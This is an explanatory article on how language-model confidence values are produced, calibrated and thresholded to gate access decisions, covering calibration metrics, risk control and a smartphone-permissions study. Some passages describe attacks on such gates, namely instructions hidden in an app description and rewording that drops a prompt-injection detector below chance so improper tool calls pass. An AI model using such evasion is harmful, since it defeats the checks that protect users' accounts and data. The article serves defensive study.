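# Confidence values from language models in access decisions: what they mean and whether they track correctness

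## Access decisions and the number a model attaches to them

In computer security, access control determines who or what may use a resource, such as a file, a camera or a payment function. RAND's reference page *Access Controls* divides the process into three steps. The system identifies the requester, authenticates it (checks that it is who it claims to be), and then authorizes or refuses the request. The last step produces an access decision, which is to allow the request, deny it, or refer it to a person. This decision usually follows a written rule, which may depend on the requester's role in an organization, attributes such as department or location, or the relationship between requester and resource. Standard advice is to deny any request that no rule allows.

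Some recent systems give part of this last step to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and attach a number to the model's output. The result might be "deny, 0.92", and a program might then enforce the denial because 0.92 is above a threshold of 0.8. This number is a confidence value, which people read as a sign of how likely the decision is to be correct. Whether they are right to read it that way depends on how the system produced the number and on what "correct" means for the request.

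### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user tells an AI agent, a language model that can operate software tools, to find a free hour for a dental appointment. The agent requests access to the user's calendar. A policy decision point decides whether to grant the request, and a policy enforcement point, which sits between the agent and the calendar, enforces the decision. *Zero Trust Architecture*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the decision point into a policy engine, which grants or refuses access and logs the result, and a policy administrator, which signals the enforcement point to open or close the connection. "Zero trust" means that a requester is not trusted merely for being inside the organization's network.

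*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardized the messages that pass between the two points. The request names a subject (here the agent), an action (read) and a resource (the calendar), and it may add context such as the time. The reply must contain a decision, either true or false. If the decision is false, the enforcement point must block the request.

The standard defines no field for confidence and no third value for "ask a person". A decision point can put either one into an optional free-form part of the reply, and one of the standard's examples similarly uses a refusal to tell the enforcement point to ask for stronger authentication. But each implementer chooses what goes there and what it means. So if a model outputs "allow, 0.92", a gate has to turn that into true or false before the calendar opens. A gate is the rule or program that converts a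 model's output into an enforced access decision. The simplest gate compares the confidence value with a threshold, the value at which the outcome switches.

A gate also keeps the final decision away from the model. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) treats it as settled that a model should not authorize its own actions and that ordinary deterministic code outside the model should make the final check.

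The model can play several roles upstream of the gate. It can make the access decision itself. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) gave models a smartphone app's permission request, in some runs with a short statement of the user's privacy preferences, and had them answer allow or deny. The model can also classify the user's intent. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a design in which a classifier identifies the kind of action the user has asked for, and the system issues a short-lived certificate limited to that kind. The dental request would justify reading the calendar but not exporting or deleting entries.

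A model can also write the policy. In *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025), an agent submits a goal and a model drafts a list of permitted tools and operations for it. A model can instead act as a guard that scores each request for danger, and the gate blocks requests that score too high.

### Why fixed rules leave a gap

Using a language model for access decisions is attractive because rules written in advance often don't cover what an agent does. The agent chooses how to reach its goal while it works. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service. Either way it finishes the report, but sending the records discloses them to another party, which permission to read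 them does not allow. The rules would cover this only if whoever wrote them had foreseen the choice.

Broad permissions create a related problem. An organization may have good reason to let one agent read, create, export and delete records, since different jobs need different powers. But when a user asks only for a summary of recent records, those permissions still allow a bulk export. Zhu and Wang argue that such permissions define what an agent may ever do without specifying what a particular request justifies. Fleming and colleagues start from a harder case, in which tasks are so new that no policy exists for them.

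On a personal phone, the owner sets the access rules but lacks the attention to do it well. Groschupp and colleagues cite evidence that permission prompts overwhelm people and lead to poor or arbitrary choices. A language model can read a request in plain words, weigh the circumstances and answer in seconds, so it seems well suited to filling all of these gaps. The model can also be wrong, and its confidence value is meant to indicate when.

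### The NIST trust score

Granting access on a score is an older idea than language-model agents. NIST calls the procedure by which the policy engine reaches its decision a trust algorithm, and it distinguishes two types. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition on a list. A score-based algorithm computes a "confidence level" from several sources of data, each with a weight that the organization sets, and grants access if the result exceeds the threshold for that resource. In symbols, a simple version is

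s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with access granted if s > θ,

where each x is the value from one data source, each w its weight, and θ the threshold for the resource. Below the threshold the system refuses, or it reduces the privilege, for example by allowing a file to be read but not changed.

The inputs to the score include the requester's identity and privileges, the state of the device (operating system version, software and whether patches are current), the requirements of the resource, and reports of active threats. Some versions also use the requester's history. For example, if a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day suddenly asks for more than 100, the system may raise an alert. NIST describes the result as a current confidence level "for the requesting account". The score is a rating of the requester and its circumstances, and nobody derived it by counting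 how often decisions with a given score turned out to be right.

NIST expects a tuning phase in which the system mistakenly refuses legitimate requests and administrators adjust weights and thresholds until business can proceed. Tuning can make an access system tolerable in daily use, but it does not by itself produce calibration, which means that about 90% of the decisions given 0.9 are correct.

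*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) computes an AI agent's readiness to hold authority as 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk. The weights and thresholds are design values that were not calibrated on data, and the score is not a probability. If each input runs from 0 to 1, the score runs from −0.2 for the worst possible agent to 0.8 for the best.

### How a system gets a number out of a model

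A language model's confidence value can come from several procedures, which measure different things. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for medical consultation, compares 27 methods, of which 10 use token probabilities, 13 use agreement among repeated answers, and 4 use a confidence value that the model generates as text. The value can also come from a separately trained component.

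Token probability is the confidence value taken most directly from the model's computation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of "allow" is e raised to the score of "allow", divided by the sum of e raised to each token's score. If "allow" and "deny" were the only tokens, a probability of 0.92 for "allow" would mean that its score was about 2.4 higher than the score of "deny". Token probability measures how strongly the model favors one token at one position, given the exact prompt. Groschupp and colleagues used token probabilities for their permission decisions where they could, but some providers do not expose them, and the team could not obtain them for GPT-5.

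A variant asks the model a follow-up question about an answer it has already given and uses the probability of its reply as the confidence value. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) compares asking whether the answer is correct with asking whether the information so far is enough to establish it. The second question seems well suited to access decisions, where missing information is a good reason to ask a person.

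Stated confidence is a number the model writes as text when asked how sure it is, and the wording of the question affects it. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models for their confidence in fixed answers to 100 trivia questions, using differently worded but equivalent prompts. The change of wording alone moved the scores by 0.04 to 0.08 on average and, with a threshold of 0.8, flipped 4% to 9% of the outcomes.

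Stated confidence can still be useful for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, which is called discrimination. In the same study, a randomly chosen correct answer outranked a randomly chosen wrong one about 94% to 96% of the time. Much smaller models do far worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

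The two methods can also be combined. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model state its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, each standing for a tenth of the scale, and averages the ten values, weighted by the probability the model gives each digit. If the model gives "9" a probability of 0.6, "8" a probability of 0.3 and "5" a probability of 0.1, it writes "9", which stands for 0.95, but the weighted average is 0.88. With a threshold of 0.9, the request would pass if the system used the written digit and fail if it used the average.

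Agreement among repeated samples needs no access to the model's internals. The system puts the same request to the model m times and takes the share of answers that match:

c(a) = (number of samples that give answer a) / m.

If the value is the share of sampled answers that match, 23 matches out of 25 would give 0.92, but 20 samples could not, because the value would move in steps of 0.05. This share measures how consistently the model gives the same answer, and a model can consistently give a wrong one. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra samples per question and found that all three supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. One remedy is to poll several different models, since, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) argues, different models often make different mistakes. The number then measures agreement among models,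 which may still make some of the same mistakes.

A separately trained score comes from a second component trained on labeled examples. One such component is a linear probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that probes ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 60% to 80% of the time on questions where the stated confidence of small models was little better than a coin toss. A separately trained score measures how closely a new case resembles past cases with a given label, so its meaning depends on who supplied the labels.

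### What to ask of "0.92"

Anyone who reads "allow, 0.92" in a log needs to know whether the confidence is about the decision, the danger of the action, or the user's intent, since it may be any of these. Fleming and colleagues score risk and uncertainty separately. In their worked example, an agent requests permission to change a firewall and restore a database during a security incident. The request gets a risk score of 9.5 out of 10, for how much harm it could do, and an uncertainty score of 0.75, for how unsure the model is of its own plan. Unlike on most scales, a higher number on their uncertainty scale means less confidence, so 0.92 would mean that the model was very unsure.

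In Zhu and Wang's design, the number measures a classifier's confidence in its interpretation of the user's request. The classifier can be quite certain that a user wants a record deleted when policy forbids the deletion, so policy overrides it. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tests whether scores that guardrails use to detect what influenced an agent's tool call can also show whether the call was authorized. The study tries every distinct threshold on these scores, and none cleanly separates authorized calls from unauthorized ones.

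Every accuracy figure also depends on what counted as correct, because it compares the model's decisions with a reference decision. The reference can be a written policy applied to the facts. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test for workplace agents, scores each action by whether the organization's rules permit it in the simulated company's actual circumstances, so the same request can be authorized in one version of the company and prohibited in another. An agent that acts without checking the relevant record is still scored as correct if the action happens to be permitted. Other references are the user's own choice, the user's opinion after reading the model's reasons, an answer set by experts, and the majority's choice. Intent is harder to use as a reference because, as Bhatia and Neuman argue, nobody can confirm it afterwards the way they can confirm that a payment stayed under its limit.

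Whether a model's answer to an access request is correct can depend on whether it is compared with the majority's choice, the individual user's choice or a written policy. In one request from Groschupp and colleagues' survey, the travel app Airbnb offers early access to new features in exchange for access to the user's calendar. Participants denied the request in 59% of 138 decisions, so "deny" is correct by the majority's choice, while "allow" is correct for any user among the other 41%. If the phone belonged to an employer whose written policy sends every outside app's calendar request to an administrator, the correct answer under that policy would be "refer". A model that answers "deny" with a confidence of 0.92 therefore matches the majority but not the users who chose "allow" or the policy. A model that gives everyone the same answer can match at most 59% of the participants' decisions,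 so 0.92 is far too high as a forecast of what a given user would choose.

The same decisions can score differently depending on which answers they are compared with. GPT-4o gave the expected answer, "deny", on five of six requests that the researchers classed as clearly unnecessary, but it matched the majority of users on only three of the six.

Tests of a model's confidence values show how reliable they are only for the kinds of request tested. GPT-4o agreed with the majority on all six requests that were essential to what the user was doing, such as camera access for a video call, and on 60% of the 15 that depended on personal preference. A test set with many easy requests will make almost any model look reliable. Meyer and colleagues got good results for stated confidence on trivia questions, which mostly have settled answers. Those results may not carry over to a calendar request that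 divides users 59 to 41. Groschupp and colleagues used well-known apps and assumed that none would try to manipulate the model, for instance by hiding instructions in its own description. Their figures therefore don't cover the manipulative requests that a model controlling access to a real calendar will also receive.

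## How to test a confidence value and set a threshold on it

Testing a confidence value requires a log of past requests with the model's decision, its confidence value and the reference decision for each request. The invented log below covers 1,000 requests. The model answered only "allow" or "deny" and used four confidence levels. Its decision matched the reference in 800 cases.

| Confidence value | Requests | Correct decisions | Share correct |
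|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| 0.70 | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| 0.55 | 100 | 50 | 50% |

### Calibration and discrimination

The model in this log is not calibrated but overconfident throughout. Its decisions at 0.90, for example, were right only 80% of the time.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses these gaps into one number. It groups decisions by confidence, often into ten bins of equal width, and takes the gap between average confidence and share correct in each group. It then averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of all decisions:

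ECE = 0.4 × |0.99 − 0.95| + 0.3 × |0.90 − 0.80| + 0.2 × |0.70 − 0.65| + 0.1 × |0.55 − 0.50| = 0.061.

The confidence values are therefore off by about six percentage points on average. This average depends somewhat on the choice of bins, because overconfident and underconfident decisions in the same bin cancel out.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence value and y is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A correct decision at 0.99 adds 0.0001 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.98. The average over the whole log is 0.142. Poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise the Brier score, so the score alone does not show which one raised it.

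The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher confidence value than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The log contains 800 × 200 = 160,000 pairs of a correct and a wrong decision. By this count, the correct decision has the higher value in 120,500 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.753. Random confidence values would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The 94% to 96% that Meyer and colleagues found on trivia questions is also an AUROC.

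The curve of error against coverage is closer to what a gate's operator needs to know. If the gate enforces only the decisions at 0.99 and refers the rest, its coverage is 40% and 5% of the enforced decisions are wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 raises coverage to 70% and the error rate to 11.4%. At 0.70, coverage is 90% and the error rate is 16.7%. With no referrals, the error rate is 20%.

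A calibrated score can still be useless for choosing which decisions to enforce. If a system attached 0.80 to every decision in the log, its calibration would be perfect, because 80% of the decisions are correct, but the gate could only enforce all of them or refer all of them. Suppose instead that the system attached 0.99 to 600 decisions, of which 594 are correct, and 0.95 to the other 400, of which only 206 are correct. This score ranks the decisions well, but only about half of those scored 0.95 are correct.

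| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Error rate when the gate enforces only the top level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four levels, as in the log | 0.061 | 0.142 | 0.753 | 5% at 40% coverage |
| Always 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.500 | 20% at 100% coverage |
| Two levels, 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.174 | 0.182 | 0.856 | 1% at 60% coverage |

The two-level score has the worst ECE and Brier score, but it would work best for a gate if someone has checked the log and set the threshold above 0.95. An operator who treated the scores as probabilities of being correct and set the threshold at 0.95 would enforce all 1,000 decisions, including the 200 wrong ones.

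Much of the recent evidence on real models comes from judge models, which grade the output of other models. Their verdicts, like access decisions, must be accepted or passed on. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that returns a decision and a probability for each possible label but writes no text. Its AUROC was 0.88 on ordinary comparisons of two answers and 0.73 on harder ones about knowledge, mathematics and code. When it had to spot false statements in free-form answers with no reference text, its AUROC was 0.498, although its average confidence was 0.91. AUROC also fell from 0.84 to 0.76 when the wrong answer was the more elaborately written one. A long, plausible justification attached to an improper access request might have the same effect, though the study did not test access requests.

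Errors in the reference labels can reverse a comparison. On one factual task, JEV had a better Brier score than the much more expensive GPT-6 (0.196 against 0.213). Li and colleagues then had people check a sample of 240 answers and correct the labels. On that sample, GPT-6 had the better score (0.032 against 0.062).

Older open models do considerably worse. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six of them on extracting information, answering questions and classifying text. Average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, error rates from 3% to 80%, and ECE from 0.05 to 0.61. On seven of the eight datasets, confidence based on agreement among repeated samples had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.82, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 for two scores based on token probabilities. On the eighth, which involved filling in structured records, token probabilities did better.

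### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a common repair for overconfidence. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant T before the softmax formula turns them into probabilities. For a model that chooses between "allow" and "deny", the confidence value becomes

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)),

where d is the gap between the two raw scores. A T above 1 pulls confidence towards 0.5 and a T below 1 pushes it towards 1. With T = 2, the confidence of 0.92 in the calendar example would become 0.77. The operator picks the T that makes the reference decisions in a labeled log most probable.

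In the invented log, T = 1.6 turns the levels 0.99, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55 into about 0.95, 0.80, 0.63 and 0.53, and ECE drops from 0.061 to about 0.01. AUROC stays at 0.753 and the curve of error against coverage doesn't change, because a larger gap d gives a higher confidence value at any T, so the decisions keep their order. (If the model can also answer "refer", its preferred answer to each request stays the same, but confidence values for different requests can swap order.) Temperature scaling therefore makes a confidence value of 0.95 correspond to about a 95% chance of being correct, but it does not help the gate tell correct decisions from wrong ones.

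A single T cannot correct every kind of miscalibration. Lowering the two-level score's 0.95 to its true 0.52 would take a T of about 49, which would also lower 0.99 to 0.52. The right T also varies with the task. Li and colleagues fitted T separately on small samples from three tasks and got 0.65, 2.15 and 4.45. On new data from the same tasks, these values improved JEV's probabilities on one task and worsened them on the other two.

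### Thresholds from costs

Once a confidence value is calibrated, the threshold can follow from the costs of the possible outcomes. Let p be the probability that access is proper. For a model with two answers, "allow, 0.92" means p = 0.92 and "deny, 0.92" means p = 0.08. Let Cg be the cost of a wrongful grant, Cd the cost of a wrongful denial and Ch the cost of referring a request to a person. The expected costs are then

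- allow: (1 − p) × Cg
- deny: p × Cd
- refer: Ch

The expected loss from allowing is no higher than from referring when p ≥ 1 − Ch/Cg, and the expected loss from denying is no higher than from referring when p ≤ Ch/Cd. With Cg = 100, Cd = 5 and Ch = 1, this two-threshold gate should allow requests when p is 0.99 or above, deny them when p is 0.2 or below, and refer the rest.

| p | Expected cost of allowing | Expected cost of denying | Cost of referring | Cheapest |
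|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.5 | 4.98 | 1 | Allow |
| 0.90 | 10 | 4.5 | 1 | Refer |
| 0.10 | 90 | 0.5 | 1 | Deny |

Without a person to refer requests to, the gate would need only one threshold, Cg/(Cg + Cd), or about 0.95. At that threshold, allowing and denying each have an expected cost of about 4.8, so referring is worthwhile only if it costs less. Li and colleagues trace this method to Chow (1970) and Elkan (2001).

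The calculation fails if the confidence value is miscalibrated near the threshold. Suppose a model reports 0.99 but is right only 90% of the time. Each grant then costs 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average instead of the expected 1. Referring those requests would have cost 1 each and denying them 4.5, so granting is the worst of the three options. Such gaps occur even at the very top of the scale. JEV gave 2,332 judgments a confidence of 1 and was right on 97.8% of them, though some of the apparent errors were probably faulty labels. If those judgments had been grants at the costs above, they would have cost an average of 2.2 each, more than twice the cost of a referral.

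The thresholds also hold only if the person who receives the referral is always right. If that person approves a share a of improper requests, a referral costs Ch + (1 − p) × a × Cg. With a = 0.1, the threshold for allowing falls only from 0.99 to 0.989, but the threshold for denying rises from 0.2 to 0.73. Denying many doubtful requests outright then costs less than referring them to someone who sometimes approves improper ones. If the person approves everything, referral is pointless because it costs as much as granting the request, plus the interruption. The evidence that permission prompts overwhelm people makes this a practical concern.

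The same limit applies when the gate passes cases to a stronger model. On the harder comparisons, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors and made the same error on the other 15.

### How much data a high threshold needs

A threshold of 0.99 is justified only if the error rate among grants above it is really below 1%, and showing that takes a fair number of labeled cases. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent grants is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for e gives approximately

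e ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n grants without an error, one can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. A claim of under 1% therefore needs about 300 clean grants, and a claim of under 0.1% needs about 3,000. A single error among the grants raises the requirement for the 1% claim to about 475.

These numbers are counts of grants above the threshold, not of all requests. If 30% of requests reach the threshold, getting 300 grants takes about 1,000 labeled requests. The sample must also contain improper requests at a realistic rate, because a test with hardly any of them gives little evidence about the model, even if it finds no errors.

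Test data runs short for rare kinds of request. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies the individual values that an agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as the recipient of a payment or a password. Recorded runs of six models contained only about 91 credential values, but a 1% claim would need roughly 300. The paper reports that 91 values support a claim of about 3%, which matches 3/91.

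Pooling rare cases with common ones can hide a high error rate among the rare ones. In the same data, values that determine where an action goes, such as a recipient or an account, made up about 12% of all values. If 8% of those were wrong and everything else was right, the overall error rate would still be within a 1% limit. Similarly, a gate could have a low overall error rate while making many errors on payments.

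### Risk control, step by step

Risk control turns this reasoning into a procedure. It uses labeled data to choose a threshold whose error rate stays below a target α, except with a small probability δ that the data was misleading. One version works as follows:

1. Define the error, for example wrongful grants as a share of all grants, and choose α and δ.
2. Collect labeled requests that played no part in training the model.
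3. Start from the strictest threshold. Count the decisions m that the gate would enforce and the errors w among them.
4. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the rate at which w or fewer errors in m decisions would have a probability of exactly δ.
5. If the bound is at or below α, move to the next looser threshold. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed. If none passes, refer everything.

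This example uses the invented log with δ = 0.05 and counts every wrong decision as an error. At a threshold of 0.99, the gate makes 20 errors in 400 decisions, and the bound is about 7.2%. At 0.90, it makes 80 errors in 700 decisions, and the bound is about 13.6%. With a target of 10%, the procedure chooses 0.99. With a target of 5%, it refers everything, even though the observed error rate at 0.99 is exactly 5%, because the true rate could be higher than the rate observed in 400 decisions. In practice, an operator would run the procedure on "allow" decisions alone, since a wrongful grant usually does far more harm than a wrongful denial.

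Step 5 has a stopping rule because every extra threshold tested is another chance to pass by luck. The alternative is to divide δ among all the thresholds tried. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) proves its guarantee for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. Its main procedure searches over many pairs, so the paper also reports a stricter variant that divides δ among them.

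Conformal risk control is a related method with a weaker promise. It counts k, the number of harmful or wrong decisions that the gate would have enforced among n labeled cases, and picks the loosest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

This method keeps the error rate below α on average over possible sets of labeled data, with no separate δ for the set actually collected, so it needs less data. With no errors, a 1% target takes 99 cases instead of about 300.

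The formula divides by all cases, including those the gate refers, so it can understate the error rate among the decisions the gate enforces. In the invented log, a threshold of 0.90 meets a 10% target because 81/1,001 is 8.1%, but 11.4% of the enforced decisions at that threshold are wrong. A gate that granted only 10% of requests could meet a 5% target even if half its grants were improper.

To meet a target error rate α when the model's overall error rate is μ, any method must refer at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all requests, because even with a perfect ranking each referral removes at most one wrong decision. For the invented log and a 1% target, this minimum is 19%. The two-level score meets the target by referring 40% of requests, and the four-level score meets it only by referring all of them. Kotte uses this formula to check whether a target is feasible before setting a threshold. At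 targets of 20% or stricter, the most successful of three bounds could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target.

### Results for judges and agents

Badshah and colleagues applied risk control to small open models that judged whether answers to factual questions were correct. They used 2,000 questions per dataset, half to set the thresholds and half to test them, and repeated the split 100 times. Average error rates stayed at or below the target for every combination of judge and dataset, but the judges decided few cases under strict targets. On TriviaQA, a judge with 14 billion parameters decided 98% of cases at a 15% error target, 78% at 10% and only 21% at 5%. On HotpotQA, whose questions are harder, it decided 2% at the 5% target. Another model supplied the reference labels by comparing each answer with a known correct one, so the guarantee is about agreement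 with that model.

The same study had an uncertain judge search the web and judge again, with a separate threshold for the second attempt, before deciding whether to refer the case. At a 20% target, this raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's coverage on HotpotQA from 35% to 86%. An access gate could similarly look up a missing record before interrupting anyone. In the study, however, searching left the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases.

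Li and colleagues set confidence thresholds for sending JEV's verdicts to GPT-6, allowing accuracy to fall at most two percentage points below that of using GPT-6 for everything. With about 100 labeled cases, thresholds chosen by observed accuracy broke this limit about 45% of the time. Requiring a statistical lower bound to meet the limit reduced that to about 5%. They then ran the stricter rule live on two new sets of comparisons. With the resulting thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, 74% of 570 pairs were sent to GPT-6, and accuracy was 90.2%, the same as GPT-6's.

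If a gate uses two thresholds, both can be set at once. MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example for a Python library, does this using simulated scores for whether an answer is made up. One of its requirements is that at least 80% of "made up" verdicts be correct. On new cases, thresholds of 0.40 and 0.50 left 8% undecided, and 87% of the "made up" verdicts were correct. Choosing by observed performance alone gave a single threshold of 0.40, which left no cases undecided, but 81% of the "made up" verdicts were correct, just above the requirement. Decisions with more than two possible answers need an extra step. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first narrows the options to a shortlist likely to contain the one people prefer, then picks from it or abstains.

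Agent actions are closer to access decisions. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to score the risk of each tap, swipe or text entry that a phone agent proposes, and used conformal risk control to decide which ones to execute without asking. With a 5% target and 1,075 labeled steps, the method chose a risk-score threshold of 0.952. The agent then executed 89.95% of steps. Executed harmful steps made up 2.42% of all steps and about 2.7% of executed steps. The paper calls the 1,075 steps a calibration pool, so this result may come from the data that set the threshold. Another experiment in the paper gave 5.67% at the same threshold, which is over the target. On a separate benchmark of 150 harmful tasks, executed harmful steps made up 4.37% of all steps and 5.34% of executed steps.

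Rahman and colleagues gave each kind of tool-call value its own threshold. With a 2% limit on improper recipients and accounts, none of the attacks in their recorded runs succeeded, compared with 39.7% without a defense. But when the gate rejected every flagged call, the agents' task completion rate fell from 35.1% to 9.9%.

### When new requests differ from the labeled ones

All of these guarantees assume that future requests and the labeled ones are drawn at random from the same distribution. This assumption often fails in access systems because organizations add tools, new users ask for different things, and attackers look for requests that the gate gets wrong.

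A threshold sometimes still works after conditions change. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after three months, when most of the top results had changed, and error rates stayed below the targets. Rahman and colleagues set thresholds on three groups of tools and tested them on a fourth, such as banking tools. Separate thresholds for each kind of value stayed within the 2% limit in all 24 combinations of model and tool group, while a single conformal threshold for whole actions did so in only 12.

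Attackers did more damage. The detector in that study worked largely by spotting text that the agent had copied from an untrusted source. When the researchers removed the exact wording, one such detector's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing. A fixed threshold set on the original attacks then let improper values through 4.8% of the time on average and 60% in the worst case. Setting new thresholds on labeled examples of the new attacks brought the rate back within the limit, but the gate then interfered with 84% of harmless values.

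A larger change in the task can make the method fail. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, and the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 runs. Adjusting the threshold as errors came in did no better. The models were wrong on at least 40% of the new cases, so meeting the target required abstaining on a large share of them. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), one of the methods designed for continual change, kept a medical model's running error rate below the target in all 20 repetitions while the model was being updated. At a 30% target the model still acted on 90.9% of questions, but an access gate would need a much stricter target.

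Detecting such a change depends on which requests are labeled. Kotte proves that no method can guarantee a target under arbitrary change if it learns the outcome only for the cases it decides itself. An access gate tends to have the opposite gap, because a person labels every request it refers but nobody checks the ones it grants. Its operator would have to audit a random sample of grants regularly. By the 3/n rule, each audit would need about 300 grants, all correct, to support a claim that under 1% of grants are wrong.

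## Smartphone permissions: token probability compared with users' choices

Smartphone permissions allow a direct test of token probability, because the user's own choice can serve as the reference decision. Groschupp and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Huawei collected 14,682 decisions from 307 people on 111 different permission requests, which they call tasks, and had language models decide on the same requests.

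### The tasks and the participants

The team chose 14 popular Android apps, such as WhatsApp, Uber and Duolingo, and six permissions: calendar, camera, contacts, location, microphone and photos. Each pairing of an app with a permission made one task, 84 in all, and these tasks had no further context. They resemble the choices a person makes in a phone's settings menu. The other 27 tasks added a short scenario, and the researchers sorted them into three types:

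- Six essential tasks, in which the app needs the permission for what the user is doing. ChatGPT, for example, asks for the microphone after the user presses the microphone button.
- Six sensitive tasks, in which the request has nothing to do with the user's action or goes beyond what it needs. Instagram, for example, asks for the camera when the user likes a post.
- Fifteen discretionary tasks, in which the permission enables an extra that some people want. Netflix, for example, asks for the microphone so that it can adjust the volume to the noise in the room.

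The researchers expected "allow" on the essential tasks and "deny" on the sensitive ones, and set no expected answer for the discretionary ones. They recruited 393 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a platform for paid studies, and kept the 307 who passed their quality checks. Each person judged 36 tasks without a scenario and 16 with one. In the analysis, the researchers excluded answers of "not sure" and "I would never be in this situation" and counted "allow once" as "allow".

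Participants denied 60% of the requests without a scenario, 8% of the essential ones, 54% of the discretionary ones and 55% of the sensitive ones. They therefore granted 45% of the sensitive requests, which the researchers thought they should refuse. The researchers attribute this to trust in well-known apps. In one sensitive task, Airbnb asks for the phone's location while the user searches for a place to stay three months from now. 29% of participants denied the request, while a version of GPT-4o that had read each person's privacy preferences denied it for 88% of them. The model's decisions therefore matched the researchers' expected answer in 88% of cases, but matched the participants' own choices in only 33%.

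Users' choices in the study are also a somewhat unreliable standard for judging a model's answers. Some participants looked up the permissions they had granted on their phones. They had also judged 472 of these permissions in the study, where they allowed 365 (77%). A model that matched the phone settings exactly would therefore have differed from the study answers on almost a quarter of these 472 permissions.

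### Generic and personalized models

The team tested six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Mistral Medium 3, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All six ran as generic models, with no information about the user. GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 also ran as personalized models, which received a privacy statement that each participant had written or dictated to a chatbot in answer to four questions. The table compares the decisions of both versions with each participant's own choice. It gives wrongful grants and wrongful denials as shares of all decisions.

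| Model | Matches the user's choice | Wrongful grants | Wrongful denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, generic | 66.49% | 16.36% | 17.15% |
| GPT-4o, personalized | 70.42% | 10.43% | 19.15% |
| Mistral Medium 3, generic | 67.40% | 10.09% | 22.52% |
| Mistral Medium 3, personalized | 69.93% | 6.42% | 23.65% |

For comparison, denying every request would have matched about 55% of users' choices. Personalization raised agreement by only three to four percentage points, and it mostly made the models more restrictive. On sensitive tasks, however, it made Mistral less restrictive, doubling its wrongful grants from 4.38% to 8.77%.

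The averages hide large differences between people. The personalized GPT-4o agreed with one participant's choices 55 points more often than the generic one did, and with another's 33 points less often. Agreement rose most for people with extreme views who acted on them, such as one who wrote that they grant every permission an app requests. Agreement fell for some people who wrote strict statements and then granted permissions freely, or did the reverse. A model that follows such a statement will be wrong about that user's choices, and it can't detect the mismatch from the statement alone.

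The personalized model also kept some of the generic model's tendencies. For 31 of the tasks without a scenario, more than two thirds of participants denied access, but generic GPT-4o allowed it for three of these. The personalized version denied those three for only 35% of users on average, compared with 91% for the other 28. Showing the model eight of a user's earlier decisions lowered agreement by about 1%, reduced wrongful grants by 5% and increased wrongful denials by 7%.

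### Reading confidence from the decision token

The models had to answer in a fixed format with a decision and a reason. Where possible, the team set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable token at each step, and requested the probability of the decision token from the provider's API. APIs usually return the natural logarithm of that probability, so a value of −0.145 for "deny" gives a confidence value of e^(−0.145), or about 0.865. In the format the paper describes, the decision comes before the reason, so this number would measure how probable the decision was before the model wrote any justification.

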